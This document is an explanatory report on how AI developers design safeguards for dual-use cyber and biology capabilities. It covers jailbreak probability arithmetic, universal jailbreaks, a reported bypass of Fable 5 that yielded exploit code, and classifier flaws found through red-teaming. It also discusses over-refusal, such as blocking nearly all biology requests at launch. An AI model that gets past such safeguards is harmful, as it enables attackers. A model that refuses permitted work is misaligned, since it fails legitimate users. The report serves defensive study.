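# Designing and updating safeguards on dual-use AI capabilities against persistent attackers

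## Dual-use capability, persistent attackers and the parts of a safeguard system

A dual-use capability of an AI model is one that serves both legitimate and harmful work. The standard example is finding flaws in software, and another is troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Developers who offer such a model to the public want to allow the legitimate work, so they add safeguards, meaning any measures that stop or hinder users from getting harmful help. Because some users keep trying to get that help, designing safeguards involves both sorting requests and countering people who study the sorting to find gaps. The stakes rose sharply in 2026, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released models that can break into well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step.

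### What makes a capability dual-use

A software maintainer and an attacker can do the same work to find a security flaw. For example, a program that opens image files might read the picture's size from a number at the start of each file and set aside that much memory without checking the number. If the number is too small, the program writes past the end of that space and overwrites whatever is next to it. To find the flaw, either person has to read the code, notice the missing check and build a file that crashes the program. The maintainer then adds the check and publishes a new version, while the attacker changes the file until it runs commands on the computer of anyone who opens it.

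Even the later steps serve both defenders and attackers. Defenders often build the working attack (the exploit) themselves to narrow a list of several hundred flaws to those an intruder could really use. A published fix also reveals the flaw it closes, which helps anyone who wants to attack people who have not installed it yet. ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, gives the model the fix for a known flaw and requires it to build an exploit. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, though OpenAI suspects that the model had seen some of the old flaws in training. While working on a second set of flaws, disclosed after Astra's training data ended, the model also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI is disclosing both to the software's maintainers, but an attacker who found them could have used them to do harm.

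In November, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said AI was helping both defenders and attackers find software flaws (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Linux maintainers had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, and Horne credited AI with getting flaws "found and fixed faster than ever". But attackers can now search for the same long-neglected flaws at a scale that used to be out of reach. Horne's colleague Dave Chismon thinks attackers have the advantage for now because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026).

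Developers mostly leave dangerous abilities in the model and try to control their use. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, filtering out everything an attacker could use would severely damage the model for medicine, science and security, and a model can sometimes rebuild a missing ability from harmless material. Controlling use will sometimes produce false positives, which are legitimate requests that a safeguard wrongly flags or blocks. Bianco (2026) complains in *The safety penalty* that false positives can delay incident responders in the middle of an intrusion. This problem is real, although Bianco writes for Talos, Cisco's security research arm, and has a vendor's interest in the question.

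### Who the attackers are

The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient without changing their goals much. These actors vary enormously in the resources they can devote to defeating a safeguard.

Curious novices have little skill, a cheap account and an evening to spend, and most will give up after some refusals or copy a published method. A criminal group has money, a reason to keep going and the means to run many accounts at once, but it will switch to another tool if that one does the job for less. In late November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, as Martin wrote in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The agency traced the falling cost of such attacks to ready-made hacking software combined with open models or illegal resellers of commercial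 ones, whose customers never have to open an account in their own name. The attacks exploited no new weaknesses, but the attackers gained speed, scale and persistence. These gains also count as uplift, which is whatever an attacker can do with a model beyond what other available tools already allow, but they are a different kind of uplift from the ability to find unknown flaws.

State teams have salaried specialists and can work on one target for months. They can search for their own bypass, keep it secret and save it for an important occasion. An attacker with a stolen trusted account may have none of these resources. Developers give some verified users a less restricted version of a model, and a thief who takes over such an account gets the same access, limited mainly by how soon somebody notices.

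OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes repeated attempts, reusable bypasses and stolen trusted identities, and OpenAI assesses both small and well-resourced operations. Its risk levels for biology depend on the actor's skill, with "High" covering a novice pursuing a known pathogen and "Critical" covering an expert pursuing a new one. A safeguard that is sufficient against the novice may do little more than delay the expert.

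### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Suppose that each attempt at one succeeds with probability p. A single attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.1%, a safeguard that holds 999 times out of 1,000, the numbers run as follows.

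| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

A novice with a free evening can make roughly the number of attempts near the top of the table, and anyone who can write a script can make the number at the bottom. When p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is small, the chance of at least one success in n attempts depends almost entirely on the product of n and p. Making a safeguard ten times as strong therefore only forces the attacker to make ten times as many attempts. Lowering p from 0.1% to 0.01% cuts the chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts from 63% to 9.5%, but ten thousand attempts bring it back to 63%. By the same logic, a model passes one of OpenAI's robustness tests only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts.

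Real attempts are not independent, however, and the errors run both ways.

Attackers learn from both refusals and partly useful answers. If practice steadily raises p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 0.1% to 1% over a thousand attempts, the chance of at least one success is above 99%, compared with 63% if p stays at 0.1%. Attackers also share what they find, so a newcomer can start with a method that took someone else a thousand attempts to find.

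The most damaging thing an attacker can find is a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of prohibited requests without a redesign for each. Suppose a harmful project needs twenty answers, and each requires a new bypass that takes a thousand attempts on average, for a total of 20,000 attempts. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker searches once and needs few further attempts to get the other nineteen answers. OpenAI's biological safeguards rest partly on the hypothesis that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, and a universal jailbreak undercuts that protection. The company thinks it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this type, and aims to make finding one slow and expensive.

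However, a thousand variations on one idea help an attacker far less than a thousand independent attempts, because they all fail if the safeguard covers that idea. More importantly, the defender can see the attempts. Suppose that each failed attempt carries a 1% chance of getting the account banned. An attacker with one account and p = 0.1% then has about a 9% chance of succeeding before being banned, however many hours they are willing to put in. With ten accounts, the chance rises to 61%, so the protection depends on how hard it is to get another account. The defender can also repair the safeguard after a success, which reduces p for that method to near zero again and makes the attacker start over.

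These figures are illustrative, and nobody outside a model's developer knows its true p. They do show that a defender can adjust the chance that one attempt works, the number of attempts an attacker can make, how much capability a success gives the attacker, and how long that access lasts.

### The parts of a safeguard system

Developers combine several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses, which works best when they fail in different ways. If two safeguards each miss one harmful request in a hundred, and their misses are unrelated, only one in ten thousand gets through both, but if they miss the same requests, the second adds nothing. For this reason, OpenAI trains its model's refusals of harmful biology requests separately from the systems that check the model's answers.

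The first part of a safeguard system is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on examples and feedback until it declines prohibited requests. This leaves the underlying ability intact, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that further training on as few as several dozen harmful examples can undo the refusal training. On a set of deliberately adversarial cyber prompts, Astra on its own refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but it is still far too unreliable to be the only safeguard against someone who can make a hundred attempts.

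Classifiers are smaller automated systems that judge whether a request or an answer is harmful and can block it. If a prompt defeats the model's refusal training, classifiers can still block the model's answer.

Access tiers give users different permissions depending on who they are. A request to test a company's network looks the same whether it comes from the company's hired tester or an intruder, so a developer can verify the tester and relax some blocks for approved work. This kind of programme is usually called trusted access.

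Later monitoring uses records of past activity to connect steps that each looked acceptable and that a user spread over many sessions or accounts. Blocking can rarely do this because it has to happen in seconds and on little evidence.

Account-level enforcement is action against a user for a pattern of behaviour. At OpenAI it ranges from extra monitoring and stricter refusals to suspension or a ban. The company concedes that such enforcement is "a coarse tool" in a field where defenders and attackers behave so similarly.

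Repair begins when the developer learns of a bypass from an outside report, monitoring or red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to defeat the safeguards. The repair time runs from that moment until a working fix is in use, and it limits how long the bypass stays useful to attackers. After a change, a regression test reruns known bypasses to check that they are still blocked.

### What is at stake in December 2026

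OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into levels under a policy that it calls the Preparedness Framework. "Critical" is the top level, and for cybersecurity OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two conditions, either of which is enough:

- The model can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working exploits, at all levels of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
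- Given only a high-level goal, the model can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from beginning to end.

In August OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that its upcoming model would reach this level. On 1 September it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to do so, and it released Astra two days later. Part of the evidence came from trials in which experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

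Two targets are not "many", and an outside test gives some reason for caution about the first condition. Irregular, a security laboratory, tested the model on real software and hardware. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives a 39% success rate on challenges graded hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none of the challenges in the top grade, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. However, OpenAI needed only one of the two conditions to be met, and the strongest independent evidence concerns the second.

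That evidence comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier AISI simulation, a small, weakly defended network with a planted way in. Zero Energy has stronger controls and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that GPT-6 Astra compromised the network in all 11 runs that finished, and that GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor OpenAI released in November, did so in all 12 of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the median successful run as 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

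AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off. The network had automated defences but no security team watching and responding, so the test gives no evidence on whether the models could have avoided detection. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they had no login credentials or internet connection, but began roughly where an intruder with a foothold would. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. AISI still regards the result as support for the Critical rating and as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

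These results approximate what GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards hold back, not what a member of the public can get from the model. At $168 a run, the price of computing would deter no criminal group and few novices, so the main obstacle for an attacker who wants this particular model is now its safeguards. An attacker who bypasses them might still get less capability than AISI saw, because some jailbreaks make a model worse at the task. OpenAI tests for that loss when it rates a jailbreak's severity.

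## Deciding what to block

Before building a safeguard, a developer has to decide what it should stop. Developers usually start with a few disasters they want to prevent and work out where the model could help an attacker cause them. They then write a policy that separates activities the model may assist from those it may not. Developers typically derive the training data for refusals and classifiers from this policy, so a mistake in it can carry over into several layers of safeguards, as Linder, Segal and colleagues explain in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026).

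### Starting from the harm

OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra covers three catastrophic cyber scenarios:

- An attacker develops a self-spreading exploit against a widely deployed system.
- An attacker disrupts critical infrastructure, such as industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery in places like power stations.
- An attacker breaks into international financial systems, with consequences in the billions of dollars.

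For each scenario, OpenAI assesses whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort needed to find flaws, write reliable exploits, link the steps of an attack and keep an intrusion going. By this standard, a model that can only do what a human expert can do can still be dangerous if it does the work in an afternoon instead of a month.

Many ordinary crimes are far less severe than these scenarios. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit them too, but a developer can't make every safeguard equally strict without blocking a lot of legitimate work. Developers can use the scenarios to decide where strict safeguards are most useful.

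A single answer from a model would not be enough to cause any of the three disasters. To shut down part of a power network, an intruder has to find a way in, gain higher privileges, reach the machines that control the equipment and learn how they work. If the intruder spread requests for help with these steps over many sessions and several accounts, many of them would look like routine network administration. OpenAI therefore assesses risk at the level of whole operations and campaigns. In 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed GTG-1002, an espionage campaign run largely through AI. Linder and colleagues cite it as a case in which requests that each contributed little added up to a serious attack.

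A written policy is mostly applied to one request at a time, so it can't by itself catch a campaign spread over many requests. It can block the hardest steps, and later monitoring then has to find the pattern in the remaining requests.

### Four categories of cyber activity

In July 2026 Anthropic published a detailed list, divided into four categories, of what the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, then its newest public model, should and shouldn't block.

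| Category | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
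| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

(The safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that a developer blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through.)

The categories depend on how much an activity helps attackers compared with defenders. Ransomware helps attackers a great deal and defenders hardly at all, while the reverse is true of log analysis. The severity of the worst use also counts. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise evading security software and moving data out of a network to check whether their alarms would go off, but it prohibits both because they can do so much harm and turn up so often in real attacks.

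The categories also distinguish between related tasks. Reverse-engineering malware is benign, but debugging it so that it runs is prohibited. Fixing a known flaw is benign, while writing an exploit for it is high-risk. Banning "malware" or "vulnerabilities" as topics would ignore these distinctions and block the people who clean up after attacks. However, the finer categories are harder to apply, because a classifier has to identify what the user wants done as well as the subject.

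Anthropic leaves fraud without malware, cheating in games and automated ticket-buying out of this policy. These activities overlap with cybersecurity, but separate classifiers deal with some of them and Anthropic doesn't consider others harmful.

### Measuring uplift against available tools

Vulnerability finding falls into two of the categories, depending on what other models can do. Anthropic aims to prevent high-uplift vulnerability finding, in which Fable 5 finds flaws that other widely available models cannot. It wants Fable 5 to find and fix flaws that many available models could also find. It reasons that blocking this would do little to hinder attackers, who can use another model, but would deprive defenders of a useful tool. Anthropic is stricter about exploits and blocks their automatic generation.

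A case from June 2026 shows how the comparison works. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic then tested weaker models on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. All eight models tested on the exploit could also write the demonstration code, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given access to routine defensive work, but not to any capability unique to its strongest models.

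Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, because the US government had restricted access to Fable 5 after learning of the Amazon report. The comparison is still good evidence about those flaws, and anyone with the report and the same models could repeat it. It is weaker evidence about what the technique might have found in better-protected software.

When uplift is measured this way, a request's risk category can change as other tools improve. Suppose that in July only Fable 5 can find a certain kind of flaw in web browsers. A request to look for it is then high-risk, and the classifiers should block it. If two publicly available rival models can find the same kind of flaw by October, the same request becomes low-risk, even though Fable 5 hasn't changed. Anthropic applies the same logic when it grades bypasses. A model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw from 2021, doesn't help an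 attacker today because every scanner detects it.

This approach keeps a policy from protecting secrets that are already out, but it has several costs.

The developer has to keep testing other developers' models, or its policy will keep blocking work that no longer offers any uplift. It also loses some control over what it blocks, because a competitor that releases a strong model with weak safeguards lowers the baseline for everyone. Users without special access can use the model to find a hard flaw only once other models can find it too, so the rule alone never gives them a head start over attackers.

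The rule is also hard to apply in advance. "Find the vulnerabilities in this program" is the same request whether the program contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that only a handful of experts would notice. A classifier given only the request has to estimate the difficulty from signs such as the type of software, so it will sometimes block easy work or let hard work through.

More fundamentally, asking whether another model can find the same flaw ignores speed and cost. If one model finds the same flaws as another at a tenth of the cost, an attacker with a fixed budget can use it to search ten times as much software. Britain's NCSC saw similar gains in the autumn, when attackers became faster and more persistent without exploiting new weaknesses. OpenAI's threat model includes savings in time and cost, and the company restricts large-scale vulnerability research by AI agents for users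 outside its trusted access programme. Anthropic considers whether a bypass significantly accelerates experts when it grades severity, but its published rule on finding vulnerabilities depends on what other models can find. OpenAI's approach seems better suited to defending against attackers who rely on volume.

Developers across the industry commonly compare a model with available tools. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), Amazon's danger threshold refers to uplift beyond "other publicly available research or tools". The Forum recommends checking whether a model performs dangerous tasks significantly better than the available alternatives. It also admits that developers have not agreed on what "significant" means, so two companies could run the same test and set different thresholds.

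### Judging the request or the person

A policy can base refusals on what a request would accomplish or on who is asking and with whose permission. Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at Irregular, argue for starting with what the request would accomplish. They gave three leading models two requests for the same actions: search a company's cloud storage for files that seem to contain passwords, copy them and erase the logs. The requests differed only in their opening words, yet all three models refused one and complied with the other. An attacker can exploit that by rewriting the opening.

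Their framework ignores the stated purpose and rates each request on five dimensions:

- **Offensive action contribution:** how much of an attack the answer would complete.
- **Offensive risk:** how much harm the attack could do.
- **Technical complexity:** how much expertise the answer supplies.
- **Defensive benefit:** how much the answer could improve someone's security.
- **Expected frequency:** how often legitimate users ask for this.

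A series of requests about one program illustrates the first dimension. Checking the code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, scanning it for common security flaws contributes a little, and writing exploits for those flaws contributes meaningfully. If the model also finds computers running the program and attacks them, it carries out nearly the whole attack.

The ratings can also separate requests that standard catalogues of attack techniques classify as the same technique. Two requests were for help making software start automatically, one on Windows and one on a Cisco network device. The experts rated the Windows version as lower risk because administrators often need it and antivirus software would probably detect abuse. The Cisco version required more expertise and was less common in legitimate work, and misuse is harder to detect on that device.

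A developer can turn the ratings into a policy by choosing cut-offs. The strictest example in the paper allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, and the looser ones use all five dimensions. The right cut-offs depend on how much risk the developer will accept, so the framework doesn't determine them. The framework also relies on experts to assign the ratings by hand, and they sometimes disagreed, especially about how often legitimate users make a given request. A developer would still have to train an automated system to do the rating.

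Even perfect ratings would not determine which high-risk requests to block, because someone running a penetration test (an attack that the system's owner has agreed to) can send the same requests as an intruder. The difference is the tester's agreement with the owner, which exists outside the conversation. Pasting the agreement into the prompt wouldn't help much, because an intruder can quickly write a convincing fake.

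A claim of bad intent is more useful than a claim of good intent, because nobody gains access by pretending to be malicious. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives verified security professionals three levels of access to some of its models and prohibits requests with stated malicious intent at every level.

A developer that judges requests by content alone can either block all penetration testers or help all intruders. Anthropic chose to block the testers on Fable 5, while Linder and colleagues suggest loosening restrictions for users who pass stronger identity checks. Each level of access still needs its own content rules, because a verified user may go beyond the approved work or a thief may take over the account.

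A third option is to control the system's output. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning service in which Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, examines a customer's own code. The customer receives a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't prompt the model during the scan, and so can't ask it for an exploit. This gives defenders some of the strongest model's help without requiring a judgement about every request. This approach works only for tasks that a developer can define in advance, which excludes much of a penetration tester's job.

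### How biology differs

In biology, a single answer is usually further from causing harm. Somebody trying to produce a dangerous pathogen has to make a series of laboratory procedures work, and when one fails, the cause may be unclear. Such a person would probably need help repeatedly, so OpenAI worries less about a single answer getting past one layer of safeguards. Its refusals, blocks and bans are meant to make the project harder throughout.

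A safeguard that is mediocre at each step can still be a serious obstacle to a project with many steps. Suppose that each time an attacker gets help, there is a 20% chance that the developer notices and cuts off access. An attacker who needs help once has an 80% chance of going unnoticed, but that chance falls to about 3.5% (0.8^15) if they need help fifteen times. These numbers are invented, and an attacker with spare accounts would do better.

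Cyber attacks can also take many steps, but the attacker may not need to ask for help with each one. GPT-6.2 Astra worked through AISI's entire simulated network in a single run, so one successful bypass could cover every step. A finished exploit is also easy to copy, and attackers can tell almost immediately whether an attempt worked. OpenAI therefore prioritizes bypasses that attackers can reuse widely, but it also tracks narrow failures that would enable one important step towards a catastrophe.

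This difference affects what the two policies restrict. In cybersecurity, OpenAI reserves large-scale vulnerability research and the chaining of exploits for trusted users. In biology, its extra restrictions cover help that makes sensitive laboratory work easier, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus or scaling up a restricted process. Laboratory work may become less of an obstacle to attackers, however. OpenAI's experts identified laboratory automation as one of the bottlenecks to watch as models improve, and a laboratory that can run and correct its own experiments would need less human help at each step.

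Legitimate and harmful work are at least as hard to tell apart in biology as in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Mistakes may also be harder to undo in biology. A defender who finds a software flaw first can often remove the danger with a patch, but biology has no remedy nearly as quick.

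Anthropic responded by blocking almost all biology requests to Fable 5 at launch and sending them to a less capable model. It then rewrote the classifier's rules to describe benign uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests sent to the less capable model fell by about 85%. Most of the requests blocked at launch were therefore ones that Anthropic was willing to allow under the new rules. Anthropic reports that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but gives no figure for how many it misses. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked after the update, so Fable 5 was still unsuitable for professional biology research.

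### Turning scenarios into test cases

A policy can look sensible on paper and still give the wrong verdict on the requests that matter. The Frontier Model Forum recommends writing detailed threat scenarios and using them to test both the policy and the automated systems that enforce it. Its method has five main steps:

1. Identify the worst outcomes, using expert advice and past disasters such as NotPetya, the destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017.
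2. State the assumptions, including the attacker's skills, tools and resources.
3. Describe the attack from beginning to end: who carries it out, which weaknesses and techniques they use, what stages they go through and how much damage they do.
4. Find the bottlenecks, where the attacker would otherwise get stuck and the model's help would matter most.
5. Use the scenario to write realistic test requests, and revise it as new incidents and capabilities come to light.

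Suppose a criminal group wants to extort a water company. The group has broken into office networks before but knows nothing about the controllers that run the pumps, so the controllers are its bottleneck. A tester applying Anthropic's categories might write the following cases.

| Test request | Category | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Make the pumps run in a way that damages them | Prohibited | Block for everyone |
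| Test the pump controllers for weaknesses, from an anonymous user | High-risk dual use | Block |
| The same test, from a verified tester with the company's permission | High-risk dual use | Allow if the tester's access level covers it |
| Set up a firewall between the office and the controllers | Benign | Allow |
| Ten routine requests that together prepare the intrusion | Low-risk or benign when taken singly | Allow most of them, and check that monitoring connects them |

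The second and third rows contain the same words, so testers have to vary the account as well as the text to check whether the system handles them correctly. The last row needs a test that runs across several sessions. The table includes the firewall request because a system that blocked everything would pass the first two rows.

The results depend heavily on which attacker is chosen in the second step. The Forum observes that its members' safety frameworks concentrate on people with little skill and generally set no thresholds for well-resourced state teams, which may be able to do the most harm. A state team might already understand the pump controllers and need the model only to find an unknown flaw in the company's remote-access software. None of the five requests above would test that bottleneck.

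## Building the layers that refuse and block

A written policy has no effect until software applies it to live requests, usually within seconds and with no person involved. OpenAI has described in some detail how it does this for GPT-6 Astra. Suppose an anonymous user asks Astra to write a working exploit for a water company's pump controllers. Four automated layers could stop the request: the model's own refusal training, a classifier that reads the model's internal signals, a fast classifier that recognizes the topic, and a slower model that reasons about the answer.

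### One request through Astra's safeguards

Astra's refusal training is the first layer. OpenAI included adversarial prompts in the training so that the model would keep refusing when a user tries to get around its safeguards. Some of the cyber training takes place in simulated work environments, where Astra has to avoid harmful actions as well as harmful answers. A refusal adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, which has to read the request anyway. The weakness of this layer is that a jailbreak acts on the same model that is supposed to refuse.

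OpenAI tested this layer with the production classifiers switched off. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of prompts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, with margins of error of about three and five percentage points. Neither figure estimates how often the models refuse harmful requests in ordinary use, because automated attackers had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. On high-risk biology prompts produced the same way, Astra refused 97.3% and Sol 5.8%. This gap partly reflects which models the prompts were written to defeat. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so Astra's high refusal rate was not just due to training on the same attacks, but someone attacking Astra today would write new prompts.

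A model can also score well by refusing too much. GPT-6 Luna, a small and cheap model, refused 87.5% of the same cyber prompts, more than the larger GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

If the pump request gets past the refusal training and Astra starts to write the exploit, an activation classifier may still catch it. As a model writes, it computes lists of numbers, called activations, which encode what it has read and what it is likely to write next. The classifier detects patterns in these numbers that tend to precede harmful content. When it finds one, the system pauses the output to the user while a separate check examines the content. The system blocks the answer if the check confirms that the content is harmful, and otherwise resumes the output.

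OpenAI introduced activation classifiers with GPT-5.6, and it applies the pausing system only to higher-risk uses. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to retrain and retune the classifiers for each new model.

A two-tier monitor also scans the messages in every conversation. The fast tier is a set of topical classifiers that check only whether the content concerns cybersecurity or the biological and chemical topics that OpenAI safeguards. The pump exploit and a question about setting up a firewall both concern cybersecurity, and the classifiers can be fast and use little compute because they don't have to tell the two apart. If any classifier flags a conversation, it goes to the slow tier. A harmful request that none of them recognizes as being about these topics never reaches the slow tier.

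The slow tier is a language model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. It is trained to match each answer to a category in a list of threats and to block high-risk answers. It should block the exploit and allow the firewall instructions. Reasoning takes time and computing power, so OpenAI runs the model only on flagged conversations. The model also enforces OpenAI's extra limits on dual-use work, so the company can relax them for verified users without training a different model.

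OpenAI can also apply stricter safeguards to accounts it has assessed as higher risk. It can switch them to a mode in which Astra refuses most of the dual-use requests it would normally allow, and the monitor takes more context into account.

### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

Anthropic has published more than OpenAI about how its classifiers work and their drawbacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to restrict. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and restrict help with purifying controlled chemicals. A model without safety training then wrote examples of allowed and restricted requests and answers, and other programs translated, rephrased and disguised them. The researchers trained the classifiers on these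 examples. When the policy changes, a developer can edit the rules and generate new examples.

The system had an input classifier, which checked the user's request, and an output classifier, which checked the answer as the model wrote it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimated how likely the whole answer was to be harmful. If the estimate rose above a set threshold, the system cut the answer off.

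An early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product. The improved version, which covered chemical weapons, used an expanded list of harmless topics, new thresholds and classifiers built from a smaller model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. With a constitution that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same method refused about 1.74% of traffic, so a broader policy seems to bring more wrongful refusals. Volunteers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, so the paper's best-known evidence of robustness does not come from the version with the low refusal rate.

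The tests also exposed an implementation error in the software that should stop an answer once the output classifier flags it. The software acted too slowly, so users could receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. Astra's system reduces this risk by pausing the text before the final check.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, redesigned the system in three steps.

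The first change was to replace the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. Some harmful answers look innocent without the request. The exchange classifier was harder to fool but cost about 50% more to run.

A small classifier reduced the compute needed by screening all traffic and passing roughly a tenth of it to a larger classifier. Because its flags led to a closer look instead of a refusal, the small classifier could flag traffic liberally. With newer models and some engineering improvements, this arrangement used less than a fifth as much compute as the exchange classifier.

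Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which is about the simplest activation classifier possible. For each token, the probe takes the model's activations (a), multiplies each number by a learned weight (w), adds up the results and a constant (b), and converts the total into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The model has already computed the activations, so little computation remains. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

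The probe has to score an answer before it is finished, but the training labels apply only to whole exchanges, and a harmful answer may open with a harmless paragraph. The researchers therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so that it could rate a harmless opening as harmless without penalty. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens to keep one odd word from stopping an answer. On about 7,000 stored jailbreak exchanges, the probe did almost as well as the larger classifier, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is a good reason not to let it refuse anything on its own.

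In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The system then decides whether to refuse based on a weighted average of the two scores. Anthropic ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to see what it would have refused.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
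| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. On that fairer comparison, refusals fell by about a third. The larger gain was in cost. If the older design still added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the new one would add less than 1%, so a developer could afford to check every exchange.

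### Making the layers fail on different requests

Two layers can be much weaker in combination if the requests they miss overlap even partially. Astra's refusal training let through 8.5% of the cyber jailbreaks in OpenAI's test. If a classifier misses 5% of those, about 0.4% of the jailbreaks get past both layers. If it misses half of them, because the same prompts tend to get past both layers, more than 4% get through.

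A developer can train layers separately, as OpenAI does in biology, and can also give them different inputs. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that a probe, which takes activations as input, and two text classifiers gave to the same jailbreak attempts. The probe's scores matched a text classifier's less closely than the two text classifiers' scores matched each other, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data. Averaging the probe's scores with one text classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two text classifiers' scores, and it used less compute.

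Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer added, using a sample of prompts from their red-teaming programme. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them. Refusal training reduced that to 14%, adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Refusal training probably looks weak here because people had written the prompts to get past it. Astra's refusal training is much stronger, so the proportions would be different today.

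When any of several independent layers can block a request, an attacker has to get past all of them, but legitimate users are wrongly blocked more often. Three layers that each wrongly block 0.1% of requests will together wrongly block almost 0.3% if their mistakes are unrelated. If two layers have to agree before the system blocks anything, wrongful blocks become rare, but a miss by either layer lets a harmful request through. Astra's system uses both arrangements. The refusal training and the monitor can each stop an answer alone, but inside the monitor, the safety reasoner can block only after a topical classifier raises a flag.

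### Setting the threshold

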